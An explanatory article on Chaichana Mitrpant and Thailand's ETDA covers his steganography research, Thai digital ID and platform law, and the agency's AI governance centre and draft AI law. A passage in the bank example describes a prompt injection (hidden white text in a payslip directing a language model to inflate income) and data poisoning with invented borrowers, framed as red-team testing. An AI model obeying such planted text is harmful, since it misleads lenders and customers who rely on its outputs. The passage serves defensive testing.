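# Chaichana Mitrpant, Executive Director of Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency: Career and Work on AI Governance

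## The agency and Chaichana's career before 2020

Chaichana Mitrpant is a Thai electrical engineer who has led the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a state agency under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, since July 2020. ETDA originally handled electronic contracts, signatures, payments and official filings. It now also supervises digital platforms and runs a centre that advises Thai organisations on AI governance (the rules, responsibilities and checks an organisation or state uses to manage its use of AI).

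### ETDA and the 2019 legislation

The Thai government created ETDA by royal decree in 2011 as a "public organisation", a legal form for state bodies outside the ministries' departments. Its first head was Surangkana Wayuparb, a lawyer who had directed the law department of Thailand's National Science and Technology Development Agency. According to a speaker biography from the conference organiser FST Media, ETDA under her leadership published standards for electronic transactions, provided security services and proposed bills to the government. The agency promoted and advised, but did not yet have a general mandate to supervise companies that provide electronic services.

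That mandate came in 2019, when the legislature passed a separate law for the agency, the *Electronic Transactions Development Agency Act, B.E. 2562 (2019)*, and amended the 2001 Electronic Transactions Act through the *Electronic Transactions Act (No. 3), B.E. 2562 (2019)*. (ETDA publishes English translations of both, but only the Thai texts have legal force.) Both Acts are dated 12 April 2019, appeared in the Government Gazette on 14 April and took effect the next day. A further amendment on digital identity, the Electronic Transactions Act (No. 4), appeared in the Gazette on 22 May. ETDA's translation (2019) defines the networks through which people and state agencies exchange information to identify someone. The Bangkok Post's *New ETDA head outlines core tasks for ecosystem* imprecisely traces ETDA's new obligations to an electronic transactions act that came into force in 2019, though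 the Electronic Transactions Act itself dates from 2001.

The ETDA Act repealed the 2011 decree and moved the old body's staff, property and debts into a new one. The new ETDA is a state agency with its own legal personality, neither a government department nor a state enterprise, and it keeps the fees it earns instead of passing them to the Ministry of Finance. A supervisory board appoints its Executive Director for a four-year term and may reappoint the same person for one more consecutive term. The minister for digital economy and society can demand reports, order investigations and stop any activity that conflicts with government policy or exceeds ETDA's powers. If the Executive Director disobeys, the minister has to take the matter to the board. This gives the Executive Director fairly little independence from the minister, because the minister also appoints the board's chair and six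 of its other members.

ETDA also serves as secretariat to a second body, the Electronic Transactions Committee (the translated Acts call it a Commission). According to ETDA's *About ETC*, the cabinet appoints the Committee's chair and eight expert members, the ministry's permanent secretary is vice chair, and ETDA's head is a member and its secretary. At least half of the experts must come from outside government service. The Committee sets technical standards, advises the minister on new decrees and approves the national strategy on electronic transactions, which ETDA writes. ETDA's head is therefore secretary both to the board that hires him and to the committee that decides on his agency's proposals, and has a good deal of influence over what each body considers.

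The regulatory power comes from section 32 of the amended 2001 law. Anyone may run a business that provides services for electronic transactions, unless the government issues a royal decree requiring the business to notify the authorities, register or obtain a licence first. The government may issue such a decree to protect financial and commercial security, strengthen trust in electronic systems or prevent loss to the public. It must first hold a public hearing, and it must match the requirement to the harm the business could cause. The decree may name any state agency as supervisor. If it names none, ETDA supervises the business.

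| Requirement | Breaking the operating rules | Operating without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Suspension of the service; removal from the system if the fault persists for 90 days | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 baht, or both |
| Registration | Fine of up to 1 million baht; possible loss of registration for a repeat within a year | Up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 200,000 baht, or both |
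| Licence | Fine of up to 2 million baht; possible loss of the licence for a repeat within a year | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 300,000 baht, or both |

Where ETDA is the supervisor, its officials can require documents, enter business premises in daylight or office hours, and seize evidence, but the Committee imposes the large fines. Thailand later chose notification, the lightest of the three regimes, for digital platforms.

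Surangkana, who still headed the agency when the legislation passed, told The Nation in *ETDA embraces regulator role* that the aim was a better balance between regulating digital services and promoting them. She told OpenGov Asia in *ETDA as a regulator* that the most urgent obstacle was overlapping responsibilities among Thai authorities. Section 32 only partly addresses this problem. It establishes who supervises when a decree does not name a supervisor, but the government can still assign any particular business to another body.

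The same Act also introduced rules for an "automated message system", defined as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to data without a person reviewing each step. A contract made by such a system, with a person or with another such system, is not invalid merely because no human took part in the individual steps. A person who makes an input error while dealing with one, and gets no chance to correct it, may withdraw the mistaken part by giving notice at once, if they have not yet benefited from the goods or services. The drafters probably had online shops in mind, and the Act does not mention artificial intelligence. But the definition depends on the absence of human review, not the type of software, so on its face it would cover an AI agent that places orders.

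### Research on secret communication

Before joining the agency, Chaichana trained as an engineer and researched information hiding. He earned a bachelor's degree at Rice University, a master's at the University of Michigan and a doctorate at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, all in electrical engineering, according to RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant*. The profile doesn't date the degrees, but the computer science bibliography dblp dates his doctoral dissertation, *Information hiding*, to 2003.

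The dissertation starts from a weakness of encryption. Outsiders may be unable to read a coded message, but they can still see that someone is sending one, which can invite an attack. Information hiding therefore conceals the communication as well as its content, for instance by embedding a message in a picture. In the German abstract, *Information-Hiding*, Chaichana reports an experiment that hid one bit of data per pixel in a greyscale image with high security and only slight damage to the picture. He also studied the case where the attacker already knows something about the secret data, and defined a class of codes that give the best possible protection against such an attacker at a limited data rate.

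He developed the theory behind the first problem with A. J. Han Vinck of Duisburg-Essen and Yuan Luo of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *An Achievable Region for the Gaussian Wiretap Channel With Side Information*, Mitrpant, Vinck and Luo (2006) studied how fast a sender can transmit a message that an eavesdropper cannot decode, relying on noise on the line instead of a secret key. The eavesdropper knows the entire coding scheme, and her only disadvantage is that she hears a noisier copy of what the legitimate recipient hears.

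Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman had shown in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel* that, without interference, the highest secret rate equals the capacity of the recipient's channel minus the capacity of the eavesdropper's. Chaichana and his colleagues added interference that disturbs the transmission but that the sender knows completely in advance. The hidden message in the picture fits this assumption, because the picture is the interference and the sender already has it.

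Their method depends on having many more codewords than messages. The sender and recipient sort the codewords at random into bins, one for each message. To send a message, the sender looks in that message's bin for a codeword that fits the known interference, then transmits the difference between that codeword and a scaled copy of the interference. The recipient gets a clear enough signal to identify the codeword, which reveals the bin and therefore the message. The eavesdropper's signal is too noisy for her to identify the codeword, and it could have come from any bin.

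The choice of codeword inside a bin thus serves both to adapt to the interference and to confuse the eavesdropper. Each purpose requires a certain number of spare codewords, and the paper's "leakage function" is the number needed for confusion minus the number needed for adaptation, both measured as rates. When it is zero or negative, the codewords already used to adapt to the interference are enough to confuse the eavesdropper.

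Whether this happens depends on the sender's power P. Write Q for the power of the interference, N₁ for the noise at the recipient and N₂ for the extra noise at the eavesdropper. The two thresholds are

P₁ = ½√(Q² + 4QN₂) − Q/2 − N₁

P₂ = ½√(Q² + 4Q(N₁ + N₂)) − Q/2

Up to P₁, the sender can use the full capacity of the recipient's channel, ½ log₂(1 + P/N₁) bits per symbol, with secrecy that becomes perfect as the coded blocks grow longer. Above P₂, the secret rate reaches its upper bound, which is the rate of a sender with power P + Q and no interference. Between P₁ and P₂ the method still works, but the paper leaves open whether a better one exists.

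For example, if Q = 4, N₁ = 1 and N₂ = 8, then P₁ is 3, and at that power the recipient's channel carries exactly one bit per symbol, all of it secret. Without the interference, the older formula gives about 0.79 bits, so interference that the sender knows beforehand is an advantage in this case. The range of powers where secrecy doesn't reduce the rate exists only when P₁ is positive, which requires the eavesdropper's extra noise to exceed the recipient's own noise by a sufficient margin. Above P₁, a sender using this scheme has to give up some secrecy to reach the channel's full capacity.

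Yanling Chen, whose doctoral examiners at Duisburg-Essen were Han Vinck and Luo, derived a larger range of achievable rates for the same channel in *Wiretap channel with side information* (2007). She stated that this improved on Chaichana's earlier result, and she confirmed that side information helps secret communication over the channel.

### From NECTEC to deputy head of ETDA

By the time the paper appeared in May 2006, Chaichana was back in Thailand at the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a government research organisation that also helped to fund the work. His position there is not given in the paper. NECTEC is part of the National Science and Technology Development Agency, whose law department Surangkana had run. Until 2011 it also housed ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, according to a former member's curriculum vitae published by ICANN,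 the body that coordinates internet domain names. ETDA then took over ThaiCERT. The new agency's first head, security team and future head all came from the National Science and Technology Development Agency or NECTEC, although neither the RSA Conference profile nor a later conference biography covers Chaichana's years between 2006 and 2011.

According to the Bangkok Post, he joined ETDA as assistant to the chief executive in 2011, the year it was founded. He later became deputy, though the year of the promotion is unclear. Sources give his title as either "deputy executive director" or "deputy chief executive director", which seem to be the same post.

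As deputy he headed ThaiCERT and ETDA's digital forensics operations. A national response team such as ThaiCERT takes reports of intrusions, malicious software and fraudulent websites, works out what happened, warns others at risk, and gets network operators and foreign counterparts to help contain the damage. Forensics specialists then copy and examine computers, phones and logs in a way that preserves them as evidence. Unlike coding theory, both jobs depend on cooperation from companies, police and other governments, and a response team can rarely contain an attack without it.

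Beyond his security work, Chaichana supervised a policy research and development team and sat on several sub-committees of the Electronic Transactions Committee, according to RSA Conference. There he contributed to laws and regulations on the security of electronic transactions, before he took charge of the agency that applies them. He also coordinated ETDA's part in meetings of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

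The most visible product of the international work was the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre in Bangkok, which trains officials and operators of critical infrastructure from ASEAN countries with Japanese support. The Bangkok Post lists establishing the centre among his duties as deputy, and GFTN's *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant* (2025), a biography written for a financial technology conference, credits him with launching it. Such a centre is a project between governments, so both sources probably mean that he ran the Thai side of the work. Neither specifies how much of the centre he designed.

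Chaichana's biographies leave some dates unclear. GFTN lists ThaiCERT among his responsibilities without giving a period, but ETDA no longer runs the team, so the entry describes his years as deputy. The RSA Conference profile, also undated, credits him with more than fifteen years' experience in digital communications and information security. He stopped being deputy in July 2020, so that experience must date from 2005 or earlier and include research he did before ETDA existed. The Bangkok Post reported in 2020 that the agency had operated for a decade, although its founding decree was only nine years old.

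The Nation had reported that ETDA would appoint a new chief executive in 2019, but Surangkana's resignation did not take effect until that December. The post went to Chaichana in July 2020.

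## Leading ETDA since 2020: standards, digital identity and platform rules

Chaichana took over ETDA on 17 July 2020 for a four-year term, about seven months after Surangkana left. He told the Bangkok Post that the agency would concentrate on three tasks. First, as secretariat of the Electronic Transactions Committee, it would finish a national strategy for electronic transactions and a plan for developing standards by that September. Second, it would prepare laws and supervision methods for digital businesses. Third, it would develop standards and services for digital government.

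He promised that ETDA would be a "friendly regulator" that would support digital entrepreneurs, many of them new to the market, rather than focus on control. The agency's budget rose 82%, from 411 million baht in fiscal 2020 to 750 million in fiscal 2021. The Bangkok Post doesn't explain the rise, though the 2019 legislation had given ETDA new supervisory duties.

His first term ended in July 2024. The press continued to name him as ETDA's head after that, most recently Spring News (2026) on 24 August 2026, so the supervisory board evidently reappointed him. The date of the reappointment and the board's reasons are unclear. Under the *Electronic Transactions Development Agency Act* (2019), a selection committee proposes up to three candidates before a term expires, and the board chooses among them. If his second term directly followed the first, it would end in July 2028, and the board would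 then have to choose someone else. He would have to leave earlier if he turned 60 before then. Nothing indicates that he had left by December 2026, but no source from that month confirms that he was still in office.

### Digital identity

Digital ID standards make it practical for an online service to rely on another organization's identity checks instead of examining every user's documents itself. An identity provider, such as a bank or a government office, first verifies an applicant's identity, typically by comparing their face and identity card with official records. It then gives them a way to prove later that they are the same person, such as an app protected by a PIN or fingerprint. When that person files a tax return online, the tax website sends them to the provider to log in, and the provider confirms their identity to the website. The standards set levels of strictness for both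 the initial identity check and the login, so a service can require more certainty for a loan than for a library card.

This arrangement fails if a provider is careless, because its mistakes affect every service that relies on it. The government therefore put identity providers under supervision through a royal decree that took effect on 21 June 2023, according to *Thailand Issues New Law to Regulate Digital ID Services* (2023) by the regional law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. ETDA has issued 28 licences for digital ID services, 方 (2026) reports in *泰國推「Big Move 2027」數位身分策略 聚焦可驗證憑證與跨國應用*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports.

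ETDA does not run all of Thailand's identity systems. ThaID is a government app. NDID is a network backed by the central bank, with more than sixty shareholders, most of them in the financial sector. It lets one organisation rely on identity checks that another has made. Biometric Update's *Thailand accelerates decentralized digital identity with NDID* stresses that NDID is neither a digital version of the national identity card nor an identity in itself.

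The national framework's first phase ran from 2022 to 2024, and the second covers 2025 to 2027. Before the second phase began, Chaichana said it should raise the number of government e-services accepting digital ID to 1,000 by 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Thai digital ID framework entering second phase*. By June 2026, 1,797 services were connected. If ETDA counted services the same way both times, it passed the target ahead of schedule. Biometric Update's *Thailand advances digital ID 2.0 with expanded digital trust framework* reports more than 162 million accounts across the main platforms by April 2026. That is over twice Thailand's population, so many people must hold several accounts, and the total can't show how many people use digital ID.

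It also can't show who is left out. According to Nationality For All, a group that works on statelessness, ThaID and the Digital Government Development Agency's digital ID are voluntary and open only to Thai citizens. The second phase is meant to extend digital ID to foreigners, companies and vulnerable groups.

### What the platform law requires

A decree of 22 December 2022, which took effect on 21 August 2023, requires digital platforms to notify ETDA before they begin operating. The *Royal Decree on the Operation of Digital Platform Service Businesses* (2022), in ETDA's translation, defines a platform as an electronic intermediary that manages data to connect businesses, consumers or other users so that they can conclude a transaction, whether or not it charges them. A web shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform. The decree also excludes platforms that the Bank of Thailand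 or the securities regulator already supervises, provided that the regulator's rules are at least as strict.

Foreign platforms must also notify ETDA if they serve users in Thailand. Any one of several signs is enough to show that they do, such as a page in Thai, a Thai domain name, payment in baht, local support staff, or paid search advertising aimed at Thai users. The operator must appoint a contact person in Thailand but does not have to set up a business there.

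| Platform | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Small | At or below both of the thresholds in the next row | Brief details before starting; yearly update with revenue and user numbers |
| Ordinary | More than 5,000 monthly users, or yearly Thai revenue above 1.8 million baht (individual) or 50 million baht (company) | Full notification; yearly update; complaint system and help for injured users |
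| Large, if ETDA designates it | Yearly Thai revenue above 300 million baht from one type of service or 1 billion baht in total, or users exceeding 10% of the population | Also risk assessment, security measures, crisis management, compliance officers and outside audits |
| High-risk, if ETDA designates it | Serious potential harm to commerce, trust in electronic data or the public | Also risk assessment and mitigation, and further duties that the Committee sets |

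The Electronic Transactions Commission's *Characteristics of Digital Platform Services Required to Notify the Brief Details* (2023) explains the first row of the table and extends the short form to some single-seller sites that host a user forum or link to other platforms.

In a full notification, the operator states who it is, what services it offers, how much it earns in Thailand, how many users it has, and which five complaints it receives most often. An official issues a receipt the same day, and the platform can open immediately. ETDA checks the information afterwards, so the receipt does not mean approval.

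Paid platforms that have contracts with sellers, and all search engines, must also publish their terms, including the main parameters they use to rank products, choose advertisements and moderate reviews. This is the part of the law closest to regulating algorithms, although operators disclose only the main criteria and not the software.

Operators who break these rules or fail to notify face the penalties that the 2001 law sets for the notification regime. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand to Step Up Enforcement of Royal Decree on Digital Platform Services* (2025), ETDA may also impose daily fines, an operator who keeps operating while suspended or after removal faces the same criminal penalties as one who never notified, and company directors may be liable. Operators can appeal an official's order to Chaichana, and his own orders to the Committee, of which he is secretary. They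 can then take the case to the Administrative Court.

The decree is also meant to address the overlapping authorities that Surangkana had complained about. It creates a joint committee that includes ministries, regulators, business associations and the Thailand Consumers Council, and Chaichana is its secretary too. Part of the committee's job is to spare operators from having to meet the same requirement twice.

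### An example

Suppose a company in Singapore runs a marketplace for cosmetics and small electrical appliances. Its site is in Thai and accepts baht. It has 8,000 monthly users in Thailand, who buy goods worth 150 million baht a year, and it earns 20 million baht in commission.

The company has more than 5,000 users, so it must appoint a contact person in Thailand and file the full notification, even though its revenue is below the other threshold of 50 million baht. It may open when it receives the receipt. Because it charges sellers and has contracts with them, it must publish its terms and explain in outline why one lipstick appears above another in the search results. It updates its figures every year within 60 days of closing its accounts.

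Its sales also exceed 100 million baht a year, which is one of the criteria for a high-risk platform, according to Mondaq's *ETDA Stipulates Digital Platform Risk Assessment and Identity Verification*. The extra duties begin only if ETDA names the company. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Introduces New Obligations For Online Marketplaces* (2025) reports that ETDA named 19 marketplaces on 9 July 2025 and that their new obligations took effect on 31 December. These obligations concern goods that the Thai food and drug or industrial standards authorities regulate.

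If ETDA added the Singapore company to the list, the company would have to check a seller's identity, bank details and product certificates before an electric kettle went on sale. If a customer reported a kettle with a false safety mark, the company would have three days to process the report, and the seller would have three days to dispute it. A seller with incomplete papers would risk suspension for up to 30 days, and a repeat offender would lose its account.

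### Notifications, complaints and enforcement

Existing platforms had until 18 November 2023 to notify ETDA, and small ones had until 20 August 2024, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Deadline Looms for Digital Platform Notification Requirement in Thailand* (2023). The Bangkok Post reported that only 109 platforms, most of them marketplaces, had sent in their information by 10 October 2023. By September 2025 the number had risen to 1,925, Chaichana told The Nation (*ETDA weighs appeals as DPS law moves toward full enforcement*, 2025). He said enforcement would become stricter by the end of that year. ETDA was still collecting data and sorting out older cases, and three more e-commerce platforms were preparing to register.

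For its first two years, the law mainly produced a register. At an online meeting in June 2025, ETDA told operators that it would review their notifications for errors, ask for missing information and issue formal correction orders. It would also hold a workshop in July for those whose data remained unclear. Tilleke & Gibbins' account of the meeting names no platform that ETDA had suspended, fined or prosecuted. It is unclear whether ETDA has done so since the stricter phase began.

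From January to August 2025, ETDA's help centre received 27,332 complaints, 20% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *Thailand sees 20% increase in online complaints* (2025). Nearly 42% concerned online purchases and nearly 37% illegal websites. The increase may be due as much to greater awareness of the hotline as to worse conduct by platforms. ETDA reported that it had resolved 98% of the cases, and Thairath later gave the rate as 99.78%. Since "resolved" could mean anything from a refund to a referral to the police, neither percentage is a good measure of how many people got their money back.

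### From "friendly" to "co-creation" regulator

Companies objected early to the burden and said they needed more time to meet the requirements on terms and conditions. ETDA's draft rules postponed these requirements from August 2023 to 3 January 2024, according to Mondaq's *Thailand Drafts Sublaws Under Royal Decree on Digital Platform Services*. The draft also let operators make some changes without advance notice, such as those introducing a new product. In 2025, an early version of the marketplace rules would have required foreign platforms to set up a local entity, but the final version left this out.

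Platform operators must consent to ETDA's access to the information they submit. In *Advancing Platform Governance in Thailand* (2026), the Thai policy research institute TDRI writes that this may raise questions about the limits of oversight and its effect on their business. In ETDA's translation, the consent clause covers only the operator's name, registration number, address, accounting period and contact details. But operators must submit their revenue, user numbers and complaints anyway, so the clause's narrow wording protects them very little.

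One can also argue that the law is too soft. The 2001 law's million-baht fines do not apply to businesses that only have to notify. A fine of 100,000 baht is trivial for a marketplace with a billion baht in revenue. Suspension would hurt thousands of honest sellers as well as the operator, which gives ETDA a reason to hesitate. Daily fines partly fill the gap between these two penalties. ETDA has responded by adding duties for the riskiest platforms and leaving the rest under light rules, which seems sensible for an agency with nearly two thousand platforms to watch. But this approach depends on ETDA being willing to suspend a large platform that defies it.

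Chaichana's description of the agency changed over the same years. A 2025 conference biography from GFTN says that he champions a "Co-Creation Regulator" model, based on working with those who have a stake in digital services. In August 2026 Spring News described the role as "Co-Creation Regulator & Facilitator", which covers laws, standards and guidelines as well as practical systems that make online transactions easier and more trustworthy. In 2020 "friendly" had mostly meant restraint towards young companies, whereas under co-creation companies are expected to do some of the regulating. The platform decree already empowered ETDA to support self-regulation and write guidelines for it. *Thailand developing digital platform landscape* (2026), from the law firm Baker McKenzie, calls the period since 2025 one of "co-regulation", with structured self-regulation alongside closer oversight and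 four new sets of rules for marketplaces and ride-sharing platforms.

So the friendlier-sounding label came with heavier duties. A marketplace that checks sellers' certificates does, at its own expense, work that inspectors would otherwise do.

### The 2024 targets and the plan for fiscal 2027

In September 2024 ETDA set national targets for the digital economy to reach 30% of GDP by 2027 and for Thailand to rank among the world's top 30 countries in digital competitiveness, according to The Nation's *ETDA works to make Thailand a digital leader in the region* (2024). The article does not give the starting figures or identify the ranking. What became of the targets is unclear, and 方's summary of the agency's latest plan mentions neither. They were poor measures of ETDA's work because GDP shares and world rankings depend on far more than one agency.

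ETDA has more control over the work in its plan for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), which it presented on 4 September 2026. The plan has four parts: digital ID, AI governance, growth of small businesses and supervision of platforms (Jaruphan, 2026, *"ETDA" เปิดแผนปี 70 ชูอนาคต Digital Trust ไทย*).

The digital ID part would move from proving who a person is to proving what that person may do. A login can show that a user is Somchai, but not that Somchai may sign for a company or collect his mother's medicine. ETDA wants to use verifiable credentials to prove such permissions. These are documents that the issuer signs cryptographically. For example, a university signs a transcript with a secret key and sends it to the graduate, who keeps it in a wallet app. An employer's software uses the university's public key to check that the transcript is genuine and unaltered, without contacting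 the university.

Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand maps wider use of digital credentials, eyes ASEAN expansion*, describes a planned framework for digital credentials that would let people prove their age without revealing unnecessary personal details. The article also describes a three-year roadmap that ETDA is drawing up with the World Bank. In fiscal 2027, ETDA intends to test credentials on academic transcripts, try ways of checking foreigners' identities against reliable outside records, and use a health app to confirm that a carer looks after a given patient.

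The government's "ONE ID" project takes a somewhat different approach. It would link each person's records across all state agencies to reduce citizens' paperwork, according to an ETDA release carried by the news site MThai (2026). The holder of a credential can decide what to show, but with linked records much depends on which officials may look at them and for what purpose. Spring News likewise asked how much control users would have over their own data once identity, rights and documents are connected.

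ETDA plans to assess what each small business needs before matching it with technology, experts and finance. The plan builds on a 2026 programme that toured 16 provinces and drew 1,697 firms, according to an ETDA release of September 2026 on the news site RYT9. ETDA estimates the programme's impact at more than 689 million baht, or about 406,000 baht per participating firm. Comparing this estimate with figures for similar firms that didn't take part would make it more informative.

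The platform part is the least specific. ETDA wants supervision to respond more directly to online fraud and users' complaints. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it has already drafted rules under which social media companies would verify the identity of sellers and advertisers according to risk, but has paused its own rules on delivery services because the Trade Competition Commission now leads in that area. Spring News raises the harder problem of how to divide responsibility among the user, the platform and the regulator when someone loses money.

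## ETDA's move into AI governance and Chaichana's stated position

ETDA began working on AI in 2022, during Chaichana's first term, when it opened its AI Governance Center (AIGC). The agency opened the centre under the government's AI strategy for 2022 to 2027, according to *AI Governance Center* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The centre writes guidelines, offers testing tools and advises officials, businesses and researchers. Its advice was not binding, and ETDA had no AI law to enforce.

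One of its guidelines helps organisations use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. BABL AI's *Thailand Unveils New Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Organizations*, an article by an audit firm, describes the guideline's five parts, which explain the basic terms, show through case studies what the technology can and cannot do, set out risks such as leaks of confidential data, help an organisation plan applications that fit its aims, and discuss how to weigh benefits against risks. The guideline's date is unclear because the article is undated and GFTN's biography of Chaichana from September 2025 still called guidelines on generative AI risks "forthcoming". Either the biography was out of date or ETDA was preparing a second document. The centre's guideline for executives is even harder to date, and its contents are unclear.

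According to Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026), ETDA's basic framework is that an organisation should set up an internal structure for overseeing AI, decide on a strategy and a plan for handling risks, and then supervise each system from data input to the disposal of data when the service ends.

### From AIGC to AIGPC

Sources differ by more than a year on when AIGC became the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC). Prasert Chantararuangthong, then digital economy minister, proposed the new centre on 24 June 2025 at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Bangkok, according to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025). Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra announced its establishment the next day, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum*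 (2025). The headline of JCN Newswire's press release *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional AI Ethics Leader* called this the "Official Launch of AIGPC". Paetongtarn and UNESCO's director-general also agreed that the centre would be a regional partner in applying UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, according to ETDA. The June launch explains why the September 2025 biography already lists AIGPC among Chaichana's projects.

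On 29 June 2026 Chaichana announced that AIGC would become AIGPC, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. In July the new digital economy minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, cited AIGPC's establishment in a speech in Geneva, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported. In late August Spring News still described the upgrade as forthcoming. By 18 November Post Today was describing AIGPC as a body ETDA had set up.

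The most likely explanation is that the government announced the centre in June 2025 and used the new name from then on, while ETDA converted the existing AIGC only in the second half of 2026. There may be no exact date for the conversion, because AIGPC is a unit inside ETDA and the change probably needed no new law.

AIGPC's tasks are to develop guidance and tools, monitor AI risks and legislation, train staff in the public and private sectors, and advise organisations. AIGC already did much of this. The main changes are the emphasis on putting principles into practice and the ambition to serve other countries in the region. According to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long national forum*, ETDA wants AIGPC to become a UNESCO Category 2 centre, which would work under UNESCO's auspices without being part of it. ETDA expects the process to last until early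 2028.

### How a bank would use the tools

ETDA's AI Readiness Scan is a questionnaire for organisations to assess whether they are prepared to use AI. For example, a Thai bank that wants software to help it decide on small personal loans could start with the scan. It might find that it has years of repayment records but nobody who could explain to a customer why the software rejected her application.

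The bank then has to choose a use case. It could let the software approve and refuse loans by itself, or have it sort applications for staff who make the decisions. The software may be identical in both cases, but in the first, a mistake directly affects the customer.

The "EIA" in ETDA's EIA Playbook stands for Ethical Impact Assessment, a UNESCO method that ETDA adapted for Thailand. In this assessment, according to *ถอดบทเรียน “AIGW 2026”* (2026), an organisation sets its goal, identifies who has a stake in the system, assesses the risks, puts safeguards in place before use, names the people responsible, and monitors the results.

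The bank's stakeholders include applicants who have never had a bank loan. A market trader without payslips may repay reliably but get a low score because the software was trained on data from salaried borrowers. The bank could compare approval rates for groups with similar repayment histories, and have staff review refusals when applicants have few records.

Post Today says the main danger of AI in lending is biased approvals that are hard to trace afterwards. It recommends keeping an audit trail, and preventing leaks by using synthetic data instead of real customer data. The audit trail is more useful against bias, because synthetic records that imitate past lending protect customers' privacy but will usually reproduce the same biases.

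In red teaming, testers attack the system before launch to find its weak points, much as specialists in computer security, the field in which Chaichana made his career, attack a network. If the bank uses a language model to read uploaded documents, a tester might try a prompt injection, such as a line of hidden white text in a payslip instructing the model to report a higher income. In data poisoning, an attacker instead corrupts the records from which the model learns, for example by adding invented borrowers who all repaid on time. The bank would fix the problems the testers found and test again.

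Someone has to keep monitoring the system after launch, because a model trained on data from good years may misjudge farmers after a drought, and a supplier's update may change its decisions without the bank intending it. When the bank retires the system, it also has to decide what happens to the applicants' data.

ETDA cannot currently require a private bank to take any of these steps. The bank's regulator, the Bank of Thailand, has more influence. In 2025 it consulted on AI risk guidelines for all financial service providers, though it presented them as a reference for good practice, according to Mondaq's *Thailand drafts AI risk management guidelines for financial service providers*. Post Today's *เจาะลึกทิศทางไทย ขับเคลื่อน AI อย่างปลอดภัยและมีความรับผิดชอบ* (2026) reports that the banks' cybersecurity response team, TB-CERT, has also worked with the central bank on requirements for the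 use of AI in transactions.

ETDA has proposed making its AI governance guidelines compulsory for state agencies. It is unclear whether the government had approved the proposal by December 2026.

### AI Governance Week, schools and the plan for fiscal 2027

ETDA presented most of these tools at AI Governance Week 2026, held in Bangkok from 29 June to 3 July. By the agency's count, more than 1,000 people attended in person, more than 24,000 watched online, and 77 speakers from 53 organisations took part in 51 sessions. The five days covered, in order, AIGPC, assessment tools, education, regulation and red teaming. The second day also included a red-team challenge for banks, according to the opening-day release, *ดีอี–ETDA เปิดสัปดาห์ AIGW 2026* (2026).

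Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta ran workshops on using AI safely. ETDA takes the same co-creation approach with digital platforms, and it has the same weakness here, because companies that ETDA's draft law would cover are teaching the public what safe use means. But they also know the systems better than anyone at the agency does, and leaving them out would mean losing that knowledge.

Attendance figures show interest in the subject but not whether any organisation changed its practice. ETDA's training target is a little more informative. According to GovInsider, the agency started with 40 trainers and wants the programme to reach 3,000 executives by 2027.

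ETDA's work on schools grew out of a case Chaichana described in his keynote, in which a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and then circulated it. ETDA responded with a pilot programme that trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and gave them a simplified version of its generative AI guidelines. It also adapted the UNESCO assessment into a playbook for schools, bringing together teachers, parents and students to identify the risks.

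In July 2026 ETDA began work on a wider framework for education, meant to guide schools and developers in choosing, building and using AI. Its partners are UNICEF Thailand, the Office of the Basic Education Commission, the state institute for science and technology teaching, and experts from Silpakorn University. Bangkokbiznews' *ETDA ผนึก 4 พันธมิตร* (2026) reports that more than 100 people took part in a consultation, including school heads, teachers, parents, and representatives of companies and civil society groups. ETDA and its partners agreed on principles such as transparency, fairness and data protection, but had yet to write the framework.

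Under its plan for fiscal 2027, ETDA intends to make impact assessment, risk testing and staff training part of how it oversees AI, and to complete the upgrade to AIGPC, according to Spring News. Neither Spring News nor Jaruphan's summary of the plan gives a target for how many systems organisations should assess or test.

### The draft AI law

Thailand has been trying to write an AI law since 2022. A draft decree from that year and a draft Act from 2023 were criticized as too broad and burdensome, according to Global Law Experts' *AI*. ETDA then consulted on a set of principles from 9 May to 23 June 2025. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*, it planned to send a draft to the cabinet by the end of July. A year later, it was consulting on a new version instead.

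That consultation ran from 9 July to 14 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the draft's release to 2 July. The earlier date probably refers to a session on "Draft AI Regulation v.4" that ETDA had scheduled for that day during AI Governance Week.

Like the European Union's AI Act, the draft sorts AI systems by risk. It would apply to anyone whose AI affects people in Thailand, including companies abroad, but not to private household use or to research and development before a product's release.

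| Type of AI | What the draft covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Subliminal manipulation; unfair large-scale discrimination based on irrelevant data; other serious risks that a national committee announces | Nobody may deploy it |
| High-risk | Systems that a royal decree designates because they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities | Human control, risk management, stored logs and reports of unforeseen risks |
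| Specially designated | Systems that a later decree names | Notification, registration or a licence before deployment |
| Content-generating | Systems that create or alter images, sound or video | Machine-readable marks; disclosure when people publish such content on sensitive subjects such as elections |

The third row of the table repeats the three degrees of control in the law on electronic transactions. The fines are much heavier, at 1 million to 5 million baht. The regulator could also ask a court to suspend a service, recall a product or, if the provider still refuses to comply, have internet providers block the system in Thailand.

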